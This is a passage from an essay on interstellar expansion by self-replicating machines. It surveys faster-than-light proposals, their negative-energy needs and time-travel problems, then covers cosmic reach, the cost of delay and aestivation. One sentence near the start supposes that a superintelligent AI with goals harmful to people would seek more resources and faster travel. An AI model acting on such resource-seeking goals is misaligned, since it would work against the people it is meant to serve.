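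Sandberg notes that if travel is limited to the speed of light, a group could escape its rivals permanently by settling beyond the distance they can ever reach. If the rivals could travel instantly, the losing side would have no such refuge.

*FTL travel summary* predicts that a superintelligent AI would want the fastest travel it could get. Part of the reason is that an AI with goals harmful to people would want more resources. An AI that protected humanity would also want to stop other civilisations from building dangerous AIs, and slow probes might arrive too late to do so.

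Without rivals, machines that could travel faster than light would have less reason to hurry. The post argues that such travel would make "astronomical waste", the loss of resources through delay, much less important, because the machines could reach more of the universe or go back to a time when it had more usable energy. Galaxies would indeed no longer slip out of reach while the machines waited. But stars would still burn their fuel, so a century's delay would waste a century of starlight from every star the machines could have used, unless they could travel into the past.

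The prospect of faster travel also makes slow launches less attractive. By Sandberg's rule, waiting d years for a faster probe pays off if

L (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds. For a star 1,000 light-years away, replacing a 0.5c probe with a 10c one is worth a wait of up to 1,900 years. But a civilisation that isn't sure faster travel will ever arrive should probably launch anyway, since 30-gram replicators take so little energy to send that it hardly matters if faster probes overtake them.

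Sandberg excluded faster-than-light travel from the study of fast settlement because it could allow time travel, which would leave "as early as possible" without a clear meaning. If a probe can arrive before it left, there is no earliest arrival date, and neither a head start nor the conversion time limits how many systems have been settled by a given year. The times for finite speeds and instant travel therefore apply only if all the systems share one calendar and no probe can travel into its own past.

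## Judging whether faster-than-light travel is possible

Nobody has found a complete method of faster-than-light travel, even in theory. Every serious proposal needs negative energy, usually in enormous amounts, and most don't explain how the journey would start. Many would also let people send messages into their own past. An estimate of expansion should therefore take the speed of light as its limit and treat faster travel as a separate, unlikely case.

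Five questions are enough to find the weak point of most proposals:

- Does it need negative energy?
- If so, how much?
- Can anyone start it, steer it and stop it?
- Do its builders have to lay the route at less than the speed of light?
- Does it allow signals into the past?

### Why faster travel needs negative energy

In general relativity, nothing can overtake a light ray travelling beside it. But matter and energy bend space and time, and in principle they could do so enough for a traveller to arrive before light that took the ordinary route. Physicists usually choose the shape of space and time first, then use Einstein's equations to calculate what matter would produce it. The calculation always gives an answer, but the matter it requires may not exist.

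Physicists usually test whether a faster-than-light proposal is possible by checking it against energy conditions. Under the weak energy condition, no observer moving slower than light ever measures a negative energy density. The null energy condition is a similar requirement along light rays, and matter that violates it also violates the weak condition. *The Warp Drive* (2025) stresses that these conditions don't follow from general relativity. Physicists add them to exclude solutions that look unphysical. Quantum theory allows small violations, so a proposal that needs some negative energy isn't automatically impossible.

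*Superluminal travel requires negative energies* (Olum, 1998) gives the most general reason why faster-than-light travel needs negative energy. Olum defines a route as faster than light if it reaches the destination earlier than every neighbouring route. This excludes false cases, such as a destination that has moved closer. Ordinary matter bends neighbouring light rays towards each other. For one route to arrive before all its neighbours, rays that start side by side have to spread apart instead, and only negative energy can make them do that.

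The proof doesn't cover many standard warp drives, as Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) note in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*. For example, if space inside a bubble is uniform, neighbouring routes tie for fastest. A separate proof from 2021 covers most of those designs.

### How much a warp bubble needs

In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of flat space that moves because space contracts ahead of it and expands behind it. A ship inside feels no acceleration, and its clocks keep time with those at home. The usual estimate of the negative mass required is

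M ≈ (v²R² / Δ) × (c²/G)

where v is the bubble's speed as a multiple of the speed of light, R its radius, Δ the thickness of its wall and G the gravitational constant. The last factor is 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms per metre.

A thick wall would reduce the total negative energy needed, but quantum theory seems to forbid one. Under a rule called a quantum inequality, the more negative an energy density is, the less time it can last. Pfenning and Ford (1997), in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, applied the rule to Alcubierre's bubble and found that the wall could be no more than a few hundred Planck lengths thick. A Planck length is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the wall would be far thinner than an atomic nucleus.

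Chris Van Den Broeck suggested a way to reduce the total energy a warp bubble needs. *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* describes a bubble whose outside stays microscopic while the space inside expands to hold a ship. But the energy densities remain unreasonably large.

Another design, by José Natário, slides through space without expanding or contracting it. In *Zero expansion is not free*, Bolívar, Vasilev and Abellán (2026) calculated the minimum amount of negative energy it would need. Because the flow of space can't be compressed, everything the bubble displaces must flow back through the wall. For a thin wall, this raises the minimum to v²R⁴/4Δ³ in the same units. The table applies these formulas to bubbles moving at the speed of light.

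| Bubble | Radius | Wall thickness | Negative mass (kg) | Equivalent in Suns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcubierre, thick wall | 100 m | 1 m | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 7 |
| Natário, thick wall | 100 m | 1 m | 3.4 × 10³⁴ | 17,000 |
| Alcubierre, quantum limit | 100 m | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ m | 8 × 10⁶³ | 4 × 10³³ |
| Van Den Broeck, outer wall only | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ m | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ m | 8 × 10³⁰ | 4 |

The third figure is within about a factor of ten of the one in *Warp drive basics*, which is about ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. Each total is a sum of what one set of observers would measure, so the totals are better for comparing designs than for estimating what a drive would require.

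Replicators need less room than a crew, so they could use a smaller bubble. Shrinking the thick-walled Alcubierre bubble's radius and wall thickness a thousandfold, to a radius of 10 centimetres, reduces the negative mass required to about seven times the mass of Jupiter. Even to travel at 100 kilometres an hour, the 100-metre bubble would need about 10¹⁷ kilograms of negative mass by the same formula. Barzegar and colleagues list blaming the negative energy on faster-than-light travel as a common error, because any bubble of this kind needs it at any speed.

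### Claims of positive-energy drives

In 2020 and 2021, three papers, by Erik Lentz, by Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire, and by Shaun Fell and Lavinia Heisenberg, argued that warp drives could work with positive energy, or at least with much less negative energy. Santiago, Schuster and Visser replied in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (2021) that all three papers had checked the energy density only for observers who drift along with the flow of space.

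This matters because energy density depends on who measures it. In units where the speed of light is 1, an observer moving at speed v through matter with density ρ and pressure p measures

ρ′ = (ρ + v²p) / (1 − v²)

Suppose the matter's tension is twice its energy density (p = −2ρ). An observer at rest relative to the matter measures positive energy density, but one moving faster than 0.71c along the direction of the tension measures negative energy density. Santiago and colleagues proved that every physically reasonable drive of the type the three papers used breaks the weak condition. With some plausible extra assumptions, such a drive also breaks the null condition.

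Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, recalculated the energy density of Lentz's drive and found regions where it was negative even for the observers Lentz had chosen. They traced the original result partly to a sign error, which arose because Lentz's formula doesn't solve the equation it was supposed to solve. A corrected version of the drive also has negative energy.

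Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, described a warp drive that satisfies all the energy conditions. It is a heavy shell of ordinary matter with a mild warp effect inside, and it moves at a constant speed slower than light. They don't model acceleration, the main purpose of a drive, and they list slower-than-light motion as a likely requirement for any physical warp drive.

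Barzegar and colleagues argue that even this shell doesn't solve Einstein's equations, because the pressure at its inner surface would have to be negative. Their calculation assumes that clocks inside the shell run at the same rate as distant ones. Clocks inside a heavy hollow shell run slower, and allowing for this makes the pressure positive. The design is still open to criticism, because a shell with pressure at its inner surface and nothing inside to push against would need some other force to hold it in place. But the dispute hardly matters for expansion between stars, since a coilgun could also launch a probe at a constant speed below that of light.

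### Starting and steering

Alcubierre's mathematics describes a bubble already in motion. According to *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity* (2026), the designer chooses the bubble's speed, and nothing in the model makes it speed up or change shape by itself. A full theory would have to specify the matter in the wall, start it from rest and calculate what happens next.

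*Alien Warp Drives May Have Left Trails Through Space, Scientists Say* (Tangermann, 2024) reports that researchers found no known kind of matter that would keep a slower-than-light warp bubble stable. In most cases the bubble disperses or collapses to a point. For faster-than-light bubbles, Barzegar and colleagues cite an earlier calculation in which radiation builds up at one edge until its energy probably destroys the bubble.

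The crew can't steer a faster-than-light bubble from inside, so someone also has to prepare its route in advance. Bennett (2016), in *Destination Universe*, calls this a sort of "Catch-22", because preparing the route quickly would require a faster-than-light machine. Self-replicating probes could prepare it at slower-than-light speeds, but the bubbles would then speed up only traffic between systems already settled.

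### Tubes and corridors

A ship would lay a Krasnikov tube on its way out, travelling slower than light, and only later trips through the tube could be faster than light. Everett and Roman found that such tubes would need large amounts of negative energy in extremely thin layers.

*Intrinsic spatial-strain shortcuts in general relativity* (Lobo, 2026) analyses a simpler relative of the tube, a fixed corridor in which space is shorter lengthwise and wider across. In one numerical example, light crosses the corridor in half the normal time. Lobo proves that the corridor needs exotic matter, because it must contain some negative energy even though the energy inside adds up to a positive total. He also proves that a light ray along the corridor's centre meets more negative energy than positive.

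If the corridor keeps the same proportions, doubling its length doubles the total mass it needs. For a 5-light-year trip, Lobo's example would save two and a half years but need about 4 × 10⁴² kilograms. That is two trillion times the mass of the Sun, and more than the mass of most galaxies. Lobo leaves open how to build the corridor and what matter could support it.

### Wormholes

In 1988, Michael Morris and Kip Thorne set out the requirements for a usable wormhole. It must have no horizon, so that travellers can pass in both directions, and its tidal forces must be weak enough for them to survive. The throat tends to pinch shut, and only matter that violates the null energy condition can hold it open.

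Bennett quotes an estimate by the physicist Eric Davis that a wormhole throat 1 kilometre in radius would need negative mass equal to 710 Jupiters, or about two thirds of the Sun. The mass needed is proportional to the radius, so a throat 1 centimetre in radius, perhaps enough for a 30-gram replicator, would need negative mass equal to about two Earths. However, the tension in the throat rises as the inverse square of its radius. In a throat a few kilometres wide, the tension matches the pressure at the centre of a massive neutron star, and in a 1-centimetre throat it would be tens of billions of times higher.

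A reader of *FTL travel summary* raised another difficulty. Each traveller adds mass to the mouth they enter and removes it from the mouth they exit. If a civilisation sent 12 billion tons of machines through a gate to start a new swarm, the far mouth would lose that much mass, and its mass might become negative. The machines could avoid this by sending an equal mass of rock back.

In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described the most complete wormhole design so far. It joins two magnetically charged black holes, and the negative energy that keeps it open comes from known kinds of quantum effects, so it needs no unknown exotic matter. But a trip through it takes longer than the ordinary route outside, so it would not allow faster-than-light travel.

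A wormhole that worked as a shortcut could give its builders early access to distant stars. In the Vega example, the travelling mouth's clock runs slow, so people on Earth could step through to Vega after three months, even though the mouth doesn't arrive until year 25 by Earth's calendar. This mismatch between the mouths' clocks leads to the hardest problem with faster-than-light travel.

### Signals into the past

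Suppose a ship passes Earth at 0.8c, and both sides set their clocks to zero as it passes. Ten years later, Earth sends a signal that travels at 4c as measured from Earth. It reaches the ship when Earth's clock shows 12.5 years. Time dilation slows the ship's clock by a factor of 5/3, so that clock shows 7.5 years when the signal arrives.

From the crew's point of view, the ship is at rest and Earth is receding at 0.8c. If the laws of physics are the same for everyone, the crew can also send a signal that travels at 4c as measured from the ship. The signal reaches Earth when the ship's calendar shows 9.375 years. For the crew, Earth's clock runs slow by the same factor of 5/3, so it shows 5.625 years when the answer arrives, more than four years before Earth asks the question.

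In general, if Earth sends its signal at time T, the reply arrives at

T × [u / (u − v)]² / γ²

where u is the signal's speed, v is the ship's speed, both as multiples of the speed of light, and γ is the time-dilation factor. The reply arrives before T whenever u is greater than γv/(γ − 1). For a ship at 0.8c this means any signal faster than 2c. A slower signal only needs a faster ship, and at 1.01c the trick works if the ship's clocks run about 100 times slow. No speed above that of light is safe.

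The argument applies however the signal travels. Celmaster and Rubin cite a proof by Barak Shoshany that a large class of warp drives, including Lentz's, would permit time travel.

A single wormhole to Vega doesn't let anyone send a signal into their own past. Someone who steps back to Earth as soon as the far mouth arrives in year 25 comes out three months after the launch. If they then send a light signal to Vega, it arrives three months after they left, too late to change anything. But if the Vega mouth were later moved more than a quarter of a light-year closer to Earth, a signal sent the same way would reach it before the traveller left.

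Two wormholes laid in opposite directions are worse, because travellers can return home before they left. Suppose machines at Vega send a mouth of a second wormhole to Earth in year 30, at the same speed as before, and it arrives in year 55. Anyone on Earth who steps into it then emerges at Vega three months after the second launch. The first wormhole takes them home to a time five and a half years after the first launch, almost 50 years before they left. A network whose mouths all travel outward from one home system avoids such loops, so replicators that build wormholes would need a strict rule against sending mouths back.

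### Chronology protection and preferred frames

Physicists have proposed two main ways that faster-than-light travel could be possible without allowing time travel. In his chronology protection conjecture, Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics always prevent time machines from forming. He argued that quantum fluctuations would build up as a loop was about to open, and their energy would stop it from opening. If he was right, the second Vega wormhole would fail on its way to Earth, while the first might survive. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would probably require a theory of quantum gravity.

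The other way is to give up the principle that all steadily moving observers are equal. Suppose faster-than-light signals can travel at 4c only relative to one special frame, which happens to be Earth's. The ship receives the question in year 12.5, when it is 10 light-years away, and its reply reaches Earth in year 15, five years after Earth asked.

Growth estimates that put every star system on one calendar implicitly assume a preferred frame of reference, which would mean giving up the equality of observers. Another reader of *FTL travel summary* points out that this principle underlies all of current particle physics and cosmology, and that no experiment has found an exception. The radiation left over from the Big Bang does provide a natural standard of rest, but no measurement so far has shown that the laws of physics depend on it.

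Some theorists have tried to extend relativity to include observers who move faster than light. Sen, Salzger and Vilasini (2026), in *Causal Trade-Offs in Superluminal Extensions of Relativity*, prove that such a theory allows faster-than-light signals unless it has some other drawback, such as severe restrictions on where experiments can take place, an observable choice of frame, or limits on experimenters' freedom to choose their settings.

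| Proposal | Negative energy? | Can the first trip beat light? | Signals into the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcubierre and Natário bubbles | Yes | No, someone must prepare the route | Yes, using bubbles in different frames |
| Lentz's drive | Yes, despite the original claim | Nobody has shown how to start it | Yes |
| Fuchs and colleagues' shell | None, if the solution holds | No, it is always slower than light | No |
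| Krasnikov tube | Yes | No | Yes, with two tubes |
| Lobo's corridor | Yes | No known way to build it | Not with one fixed corridor |
| Shortcut wormhole | Yes | No, a mouth must travel there first | Yes, if the mouths form a loop |
| Maldacena, Milekhin and Popov's wormhole | Yes, from known quantum effects | No, the outside route is faster | No |

### Time dilation as a substitute

Travellers who only want to arrive within their own lifetimes don't need faster-than-light travel. At 0.99995c, a flight of 1,000 light-years takes ten years on board and 1,000 years for everyone else. Experiments with clocks and particles have confirmed this effect of relativity many times.

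How far a ship can travel in a given time on board depends heavily on whether it has to stop. Barzegar and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan in which a steadily accelerating ship covers 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years of its own time. Sagan's ship, which brakes for the second half of the trip, reaches only the centre of the galaxy in that time.

Reiss and Feng calculate what a whole civilisation on such ships would need. A vessel of 10¹³ kilograms, about the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid, would take about 3 × 10²² watts to accelerate at 1 g. The Sun's output could drive about 13,000 of them at once. The ships would reach a time-dilation factor of 10,000 and cover 20,000 light-years per leg while 20 years passed on board. They also consider orbiting the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, where people could tolerate a time-dilation factor of about 100.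 Around a million stars lie within 100 light-years of the black hole, so travellers living there could reach any of them in about a year of their own time.

Time dilation doesn't help anyone who stays behind. A traveller who returned from the galactic centre would find that tens of thousands of years had passed on Earth. It wouldn't make the frontier expand faster, but it could help machines by slowing the decay of their fuel and stored instructions. At 0.99c, tritium lasts seven times longer as measured from Earth, although the probe also has to withstand much more intense radiation from the gas it hits.

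### What would change the verdict

A convincing proposal would have to specify the matter involved and describe a system that starts from ordinary conditions, accelerates past the speed of light without falling apart, and satisfies the energy conditions for every observer. The Lentz case illustrates why showing positive energy for one set of observers is not enough. If the system needed negative energy, the proposal would have to show that quantum theory allows the required amount for the required time. Lobo lists modelling the matter that would support the corridor as a next step. No proposal has yet met all these conditions.

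Laboratory results could also make faster-than-light travel seem more likely. An experiment that produced large amounts of long-lasting negative energy would remove the biggest objection to wormholes and warp bubbles. Evidence that the laws of physics differ slightly for observers moving at different speeds would make a preferred frame more plausible, which would in turn make it more plausible that faster-than-light travel could exist without time travel. A repeatable signal that travelled faster than light through empty space would settle the question.

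Astronomers might find evidence as well. The negative matter in a wormhole mouth would bend starlight differently from ordinary matter, and Bennett describes a proposal to look for this in surveys of gravitational lenses. According to Tangermann, a collapsing warp bubble would give off gravitational waves unlike those from a typical pair of merging black holes. Barzegar and colleagues think searching for these waves makes little sense, because a civilisation able to build a bubble would presumably know it would collapse. Although we could conclude almost nothing from a failed search, detecting such a wave would still be strong evidence that somebody had tried to build a warp bubble.

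## How much can ever be reached, and when to spend it

If nothing travels faster than light, a machine civilisation that sets out now can reach at most about 20 billion galaxies. At half the speed of light it can reach about an eighth of them, provided its probes keep stopping to regain speed. Cosmic expansion puts all other galaxies permanently out of reach. Waiting a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only one in 5,000, so the machines would have time to decide whether to use their resources at once or save them until the universe is colder.

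### The ceiling on growth

Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but the space between clusters is stretching faster and faster. Under the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" drives this acceleration, the distances between clusters will eventually double every 12 billion years (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

It helps to measure distances on a map of the universe as it is today. Once everything has moved twice as far apart, light needs two years to cross one light-year on this map. The farthest it can ever get is

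r = c ∫ dt / a(t)

where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today. If a doubled every 12 billion years from now on, r would be 12 / ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years, even for light that travelled forever. The exact figure is 16.5 billion, because the universe is still expanding a little faster than this. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe, and no probe can ever get beyond it. We can observe regions up to 46.4 billion light-years away, so only (16.5/46.4)³, or 4.5 per cent, of the observable universe is within reach.

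Ord explains that light we send can sometimes reach galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away, even though they recede faster than light, because the expansion of space also carries the light outward. Many writers treat that distance as the limit, which leaves out a third of the reachable galaxies.

If a frontier keeps a constant speed v relative to the galaxies it passes, its distance from home after t billion years is roughly

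r = 16.5 × (v/c) × (1 − 2^(−t/12)) billion light-years

For the first few billion years, the number of galaxies inside the frontier grows with the cube of time, as in the earlier formulas. Then growth levels off. The frontier takes about 30 billion years to pass half of the galaxies it will ever reach, 60 billion to pass 90 per cent and 100 billion to pass 99 per cent.

Between galaxies, the frontier moves nearly as fast as the probes, because conversion takes so little time compared with travel. A hop of 10 million light-years takes 20 million years at 0.5c, so even a 5,000-year stop for conversion would add only 0.025%.

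### Coasting and refuelling

A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it, because each galaxy it passes is moving away from home faster than the last. The formula above doesn't include this slowing. The probe's momentum relative to its surroundings halves each time the distances between galaxies double. When they have doubled from today's values, in about 11 billion years, a probe launched now at 0.5c will have slowed to 0.28c, and one launched at 0.99c to 0.96c.

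Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could coast after a single launch. Sandberg later compared this with probes that stop in galaxies along the way, use their resources and set off again at full speed. At 0.5c, stopping once every billion years adds 86 per cent to the distance, and more stops could raise this to at most 90 per cent. At 0.8c, stopping once every billion years adds 60 per cent, and more stops could raise this to at most 61 per cent. The table's figures for frequent stops follow from Sandberg's result that the reach is then proportional to the probe's speed.

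| Launch speed | Reach when coasting (billion light-years) | Bright galaxies | Reach with frequent stops (billion light-years) | Bright galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 | 116 million | 7.7 | 800 million |
| 0.8c | 7.6 | 762 million | 12.3 | 3.2 billion |
| 0.99c | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 15.2 | 6.1 billion |

Travelling 90 per cent farther brings nearly seven times as many galaxies within reach. A 0.5c probe that stops to refuel gets slightly farther than a 0.8c probe that coasts, so stopping is a good substitute for a better engine. It also takes few resources, since each stop needs to relaunch only one probe and a few spares. Sandberg suggests placing stops about 100 million parsecs apart, the typical width of the empty regions between galaxies. A 0.5c probe would take about 650 million years to travel that far.

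A slow coasting probe can get only half as far as v₀/H, where v₀ is its launch speed and H the expansion rate. Sandberg gives v₀/H as the limit for a coasting probe, but that formula applies to a probe that keeps its speed. The halved distance agrees with Ord's account and with Sandberg's own numerical results.

The galaxy counts in the table aren't comparable with Ord's 20 billion. Ord's figure, which assumes travel at the speed of light, is about five times Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion at 0.99c, but the extra speed increases the number of reachable galaxies by only about 50 per cent. Most of the remaining difference arises because Ord includes faint galaxies and so counts about 2.4 times as many per unit of volume.

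Slow probes can reach far less. At 0.01c, the speed Ivliev proposes, probes that stop regularly can reach 165 million light-years. A sphere of that radius would contain about 20,000 galaxies at the average density of galaxies. A probe slower than about 0.002c couldn't escape the Milky Way from our part of it, so it would need to gain speed from other stars' gravity or launch from farther out.

### The cost of delay

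For every year the machines wait, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year on today's map. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 5 billion. Ord gives the loss as three galaxies a year. It reaches 0.2 per cent after ten million years, 2 per cent after 100 million and about 20 per cent after a billion. These percentages are nearly the same for slower probes, although fewer galaxies are at stake.

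Almost any improvement would justify waiting. How far the probes can travel is proportional to their speed, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes them faster by one part in 16.5 billion. A year's delay is also worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about this trade-off in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that the accessible universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so each year of delay loses a great many potential lives. But he concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should put safety before speed, because a catastrophe that prevented expansion would lose everything. By Ord's figures, it would take more than 50 million years of delay to lose one per cent of the reachable galaxies. If expansion would otherwise probably succeed, reducing the risk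 of permanent failure by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of roughly that length.

A civilisation that delays also risks dying out while it is confined to one star system. If the chance of that is one in a million each year, the expected loss from a year's delay is over 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. A good argument for leaving quickly would therefore rest on the dangers of staying in one place rather than on cosmic expansion.

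The phrase "astronomical waste" can cause confusion. The EA Forum topic entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use it for the loss from a failed expansion instead of a late one. The two losses differ greatly in size, so an estimate that uses the phrase should specify which one it measures.

### Is an unused star a loss?

Some philosophers would reject the idea that an empty galaxy is a loss at all. On a person-affecting view, an action is good or bad only because of what it does to people who exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never being born. Bostrom shows how much this matters in a paper on when to build superintelligent AI, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). It considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful AI could extend this to 1,400. Launching the AI immediately would then give them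 a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, most of the best delays are still only a few years, although they are longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The priority on safety in *Astronomical Waste* therefore depends on counting people who don't exist yet.

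A star that nobody is using also keeps most of its energy. The Sun turns less than one part in ten trillion of its mass into light each year, and stars typically radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass over their whole lives. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. If machines could get energy this way, a year of unused sunlight would waste about one part in a trillion of what the Sun could supply, less than a hundredth of the share of galaxies lost to expansion each year. If they could use only sunlight, they would lose roughly one part in 5 billion of the Sun's remaining supply each year, about the same as the loss from expansion. Nobody has worked out how to feed a star to a black hole, so any estimate of this loss depends on a guess about engineering.

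Distant resources may also be useless for some purposes. A civilisation that values knowledge only if all its members can share it gains little from galaxies with which it will eventually lose contact, whereas one that wants as many happy minds as possible gains from those galaxies too. If another civilisation uses a star first, the star is wasted only if our own use is the only one that counts.

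### Saving energy for a colder universe

Waiting might even let a civilisation do more computing with the same fuel, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, falls as the universe cools. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that advanced civilisations might gather resources, then shut down for hundreds of billions of years or more before using them. They call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot season, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens.

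The radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin, halves in temperature each time the universe doubles in size. It can't fall below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own at that temperature. Cooling that far takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years at 12 billion years per halving, though the paper gives 1.4 trillion. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. If the machines converted the Earth's whole mass into energy at that point, they could erase more bits than by converting the entire observable universe now.

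Practical machines would probably never approach the 10³⁰ limit, because computers heat themselves. The number of erasures possible with a fixed supply of energy rises only with the fourth root of the time taken to spend it, so taking sixteen times as long only doubles the number. The table applies this to a civilisation with a radius of 50 million parsecs that turns 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms of matter into energy.

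| When and how it spends the energy | Temperature (K) | Erasures | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's background temperature | 2.7 | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
| Slowly, over 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| At the temperature where further cooling stops reducing errors | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| At the lowest possible temperature | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |

The second row applies if proton decay destroys the hardware after about 10³³ years. The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, which must be a mistake, since the same energy is enough for more erasures than that today. Sandberg and colleagues consider the third row more realistic than the fourth, in which the whole civilisation would have to cool for 10¹⁷ years after erasing a single bit. Their analysis therefore puts a plausible gain closer to 10⁸ than to 10³⁰.

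### The reply to aestivation

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no reason to wait before computing. They point out that the aestivation argument assumes all the disorder from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation. It could instead go into any matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and today's universe is full of such matter.

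An ideal engine running on the heat flow between two equal blocks of rock, one at 600 kelvin and the other at 300, can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting heat into the cooler block. The engine stops when both blocks reach 450 kelvin. By then the machine has erased about one bit for every four atoms in the two blocks, regardless of the sky's temperature. In principle the process is reversible, so it wastes nothing that the machines could have used later.

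Waiting helps only once the machines have used up all such differences and everything they control is at one temperature, T_R. They can then run an engine between this matter and the colder sky, at temperature T. If the matter has heat capacity C, the number of bits they can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

With matter at 300 kelvin and the sky at 2.7, the term in the second bracket is 105. If the machines wait 40 billion years for the sky to become ten times colder, it is 1,103. Machines that use the 105 immediately gain almost nothing more by cooling along with the sky, because the temperature difference at each step is tiny. So waiting does help at this stage. But Bennett and colleagues note that the machines could delay this stage further by enclosing part of the background radiation in a box and putting heat into it, which would give them a reason to take control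 of more matter instead of going dormant.

The bonus for matter that has already reached a single temperature still holds despite this criticism, and computing now needn't reduce it. Its size is uncertain, because the thinning background radiation would absorb heat ever more slowly and no insulation is perfect. Computing slowly also makes sense at any temperature, since running a step faster wastes more energy through a kind of friction. An estimate shouldn't multiply a civilisation's computation by 10³⁰ just because it is patient, or assume that a rational civilisation would stay idle until the universe cools.

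### Gathering matter before it recedes

The expansion of the universe will separate the Milky Way from everything except the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that its gravity helps hold together. A civilisation that wanted a large stock of matter in one place would have to move the matter or move itself.

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, suggests surrounding stars with Dyson swarms and using the stars' own light to propel them home. If all of a Sun-like star's output became kinetic energy, the star would reach 0.012c after a billion years. Heavier stars would burn out on the way and much lighter ones would be too dim to overcome the expansion of the universe, so the best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. With a top speed of 0.1c, machines could collect stars from about 200 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, they would have several thousand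 times as much starlight as the Local Group alone would provide.

Hooper does not specify how to turn the light into motion. Mirrors that reflected it in one direction would add only 0.00007c to the star's speed in a billion years. A rocket that expelled part of the star could reach a much higher speed. But a rocket with a constant exhaust speed can put at most 65 per cent of its energy into the motion of what remains, and reaching that limit requires expelling four fifths of its starting mass.

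Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that nobody knows how to move a star, and that Sun-like stars last only about ten billion years. Each large cluster of galaxies already contains the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways, gathered by gravity. The nearest, Virgo, is 50 million light-years away, so a probe at 0.5c could reach it in about 100 million years. Travelling to a cluster is a much better plan for replicators than moving stars, because they need to send only a probe and can build everything else on arrival.

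Sandberg and colleagues calculated that machines travelling out at the speed of light and sending matter home with perfect rockets could deliver 7.7 per cent of the mass within reach, or 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. The rest would be used as propellant. Most of the mass within reach is dark matter and thin gas, though, and if neither can power a rocket, the amount delivered falls about a hundredfold. Moving matter makes sense only for a project that needs it all in one place. If the goal is just to perform as many calculations as possible, the machines should do them where the matter already is.

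### The end of growth

By the time the last new galaxies come within reach, groups of galaxies are already losing contact with each other. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, neither probes nor messages can cross between neighbouring groups. Earlier estimates range from 100 to 175 billion years. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

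Many settled galaxies lose touch with home much sooner. A probe can report back only if its arrival leaves enough time for a signal to return. If it travels at a fraction f of the speed of light, this limits its distance to

d = 16.5 / (1/f + 1) billion light-years

Probes that travel at 0.5c and keep stopping to refuel can reach galaxies up to 8.25 billion light-years away. They could report their arrival home only from galaxies within 5.5 billion light-years, which make up (5.5/8.25)³, or 30 per cent, of those they settle. Probes in the other 70 per cent would have to act on whatever instructions they had taken with them.

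| Years from now | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | The frontier has passed half of the galaxies it will ever reach |
| 100 billion | It has passed 99 per cent |
| 150 billion | Groups and clusters lose contact with one another |
| 450 billion | The Local Group has merged into a single galaxy |
| 1.2 trillion | The background radiation reaches its lowest temperature |
| 1 to 100 trillion | Star formation ends |
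| 10¹⁹ | Galaxies have lost most of their stars |

From then on, each isolated group has a fixed stock of matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that stars and their remains make up less than 1 per cent of the mass in the region that 0.5c probes can reach by coasting, while thin gas between galaxies makes up 14 per cent and dark matter 85 per cent. Learning to use dark matter would therefore multiply the stock about a hundredfold, while raising the launch speed to 0.99c would multiply it by only 36.

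A fixed stock also allows only a finite amount of irreversible computation. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, Dyson argued that machines could avoid this limit in a universe whose expansion kept slowing down. They would hibernate for longer and longer periods and perform infinitely many calculations with finite energy. Constant dark energy rules this out, because the temperature stops falling and erasing each bit then takes a fixed minimum amount of energy. *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) concluded that every civilisation must eventually end in such a universe, and that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any other.

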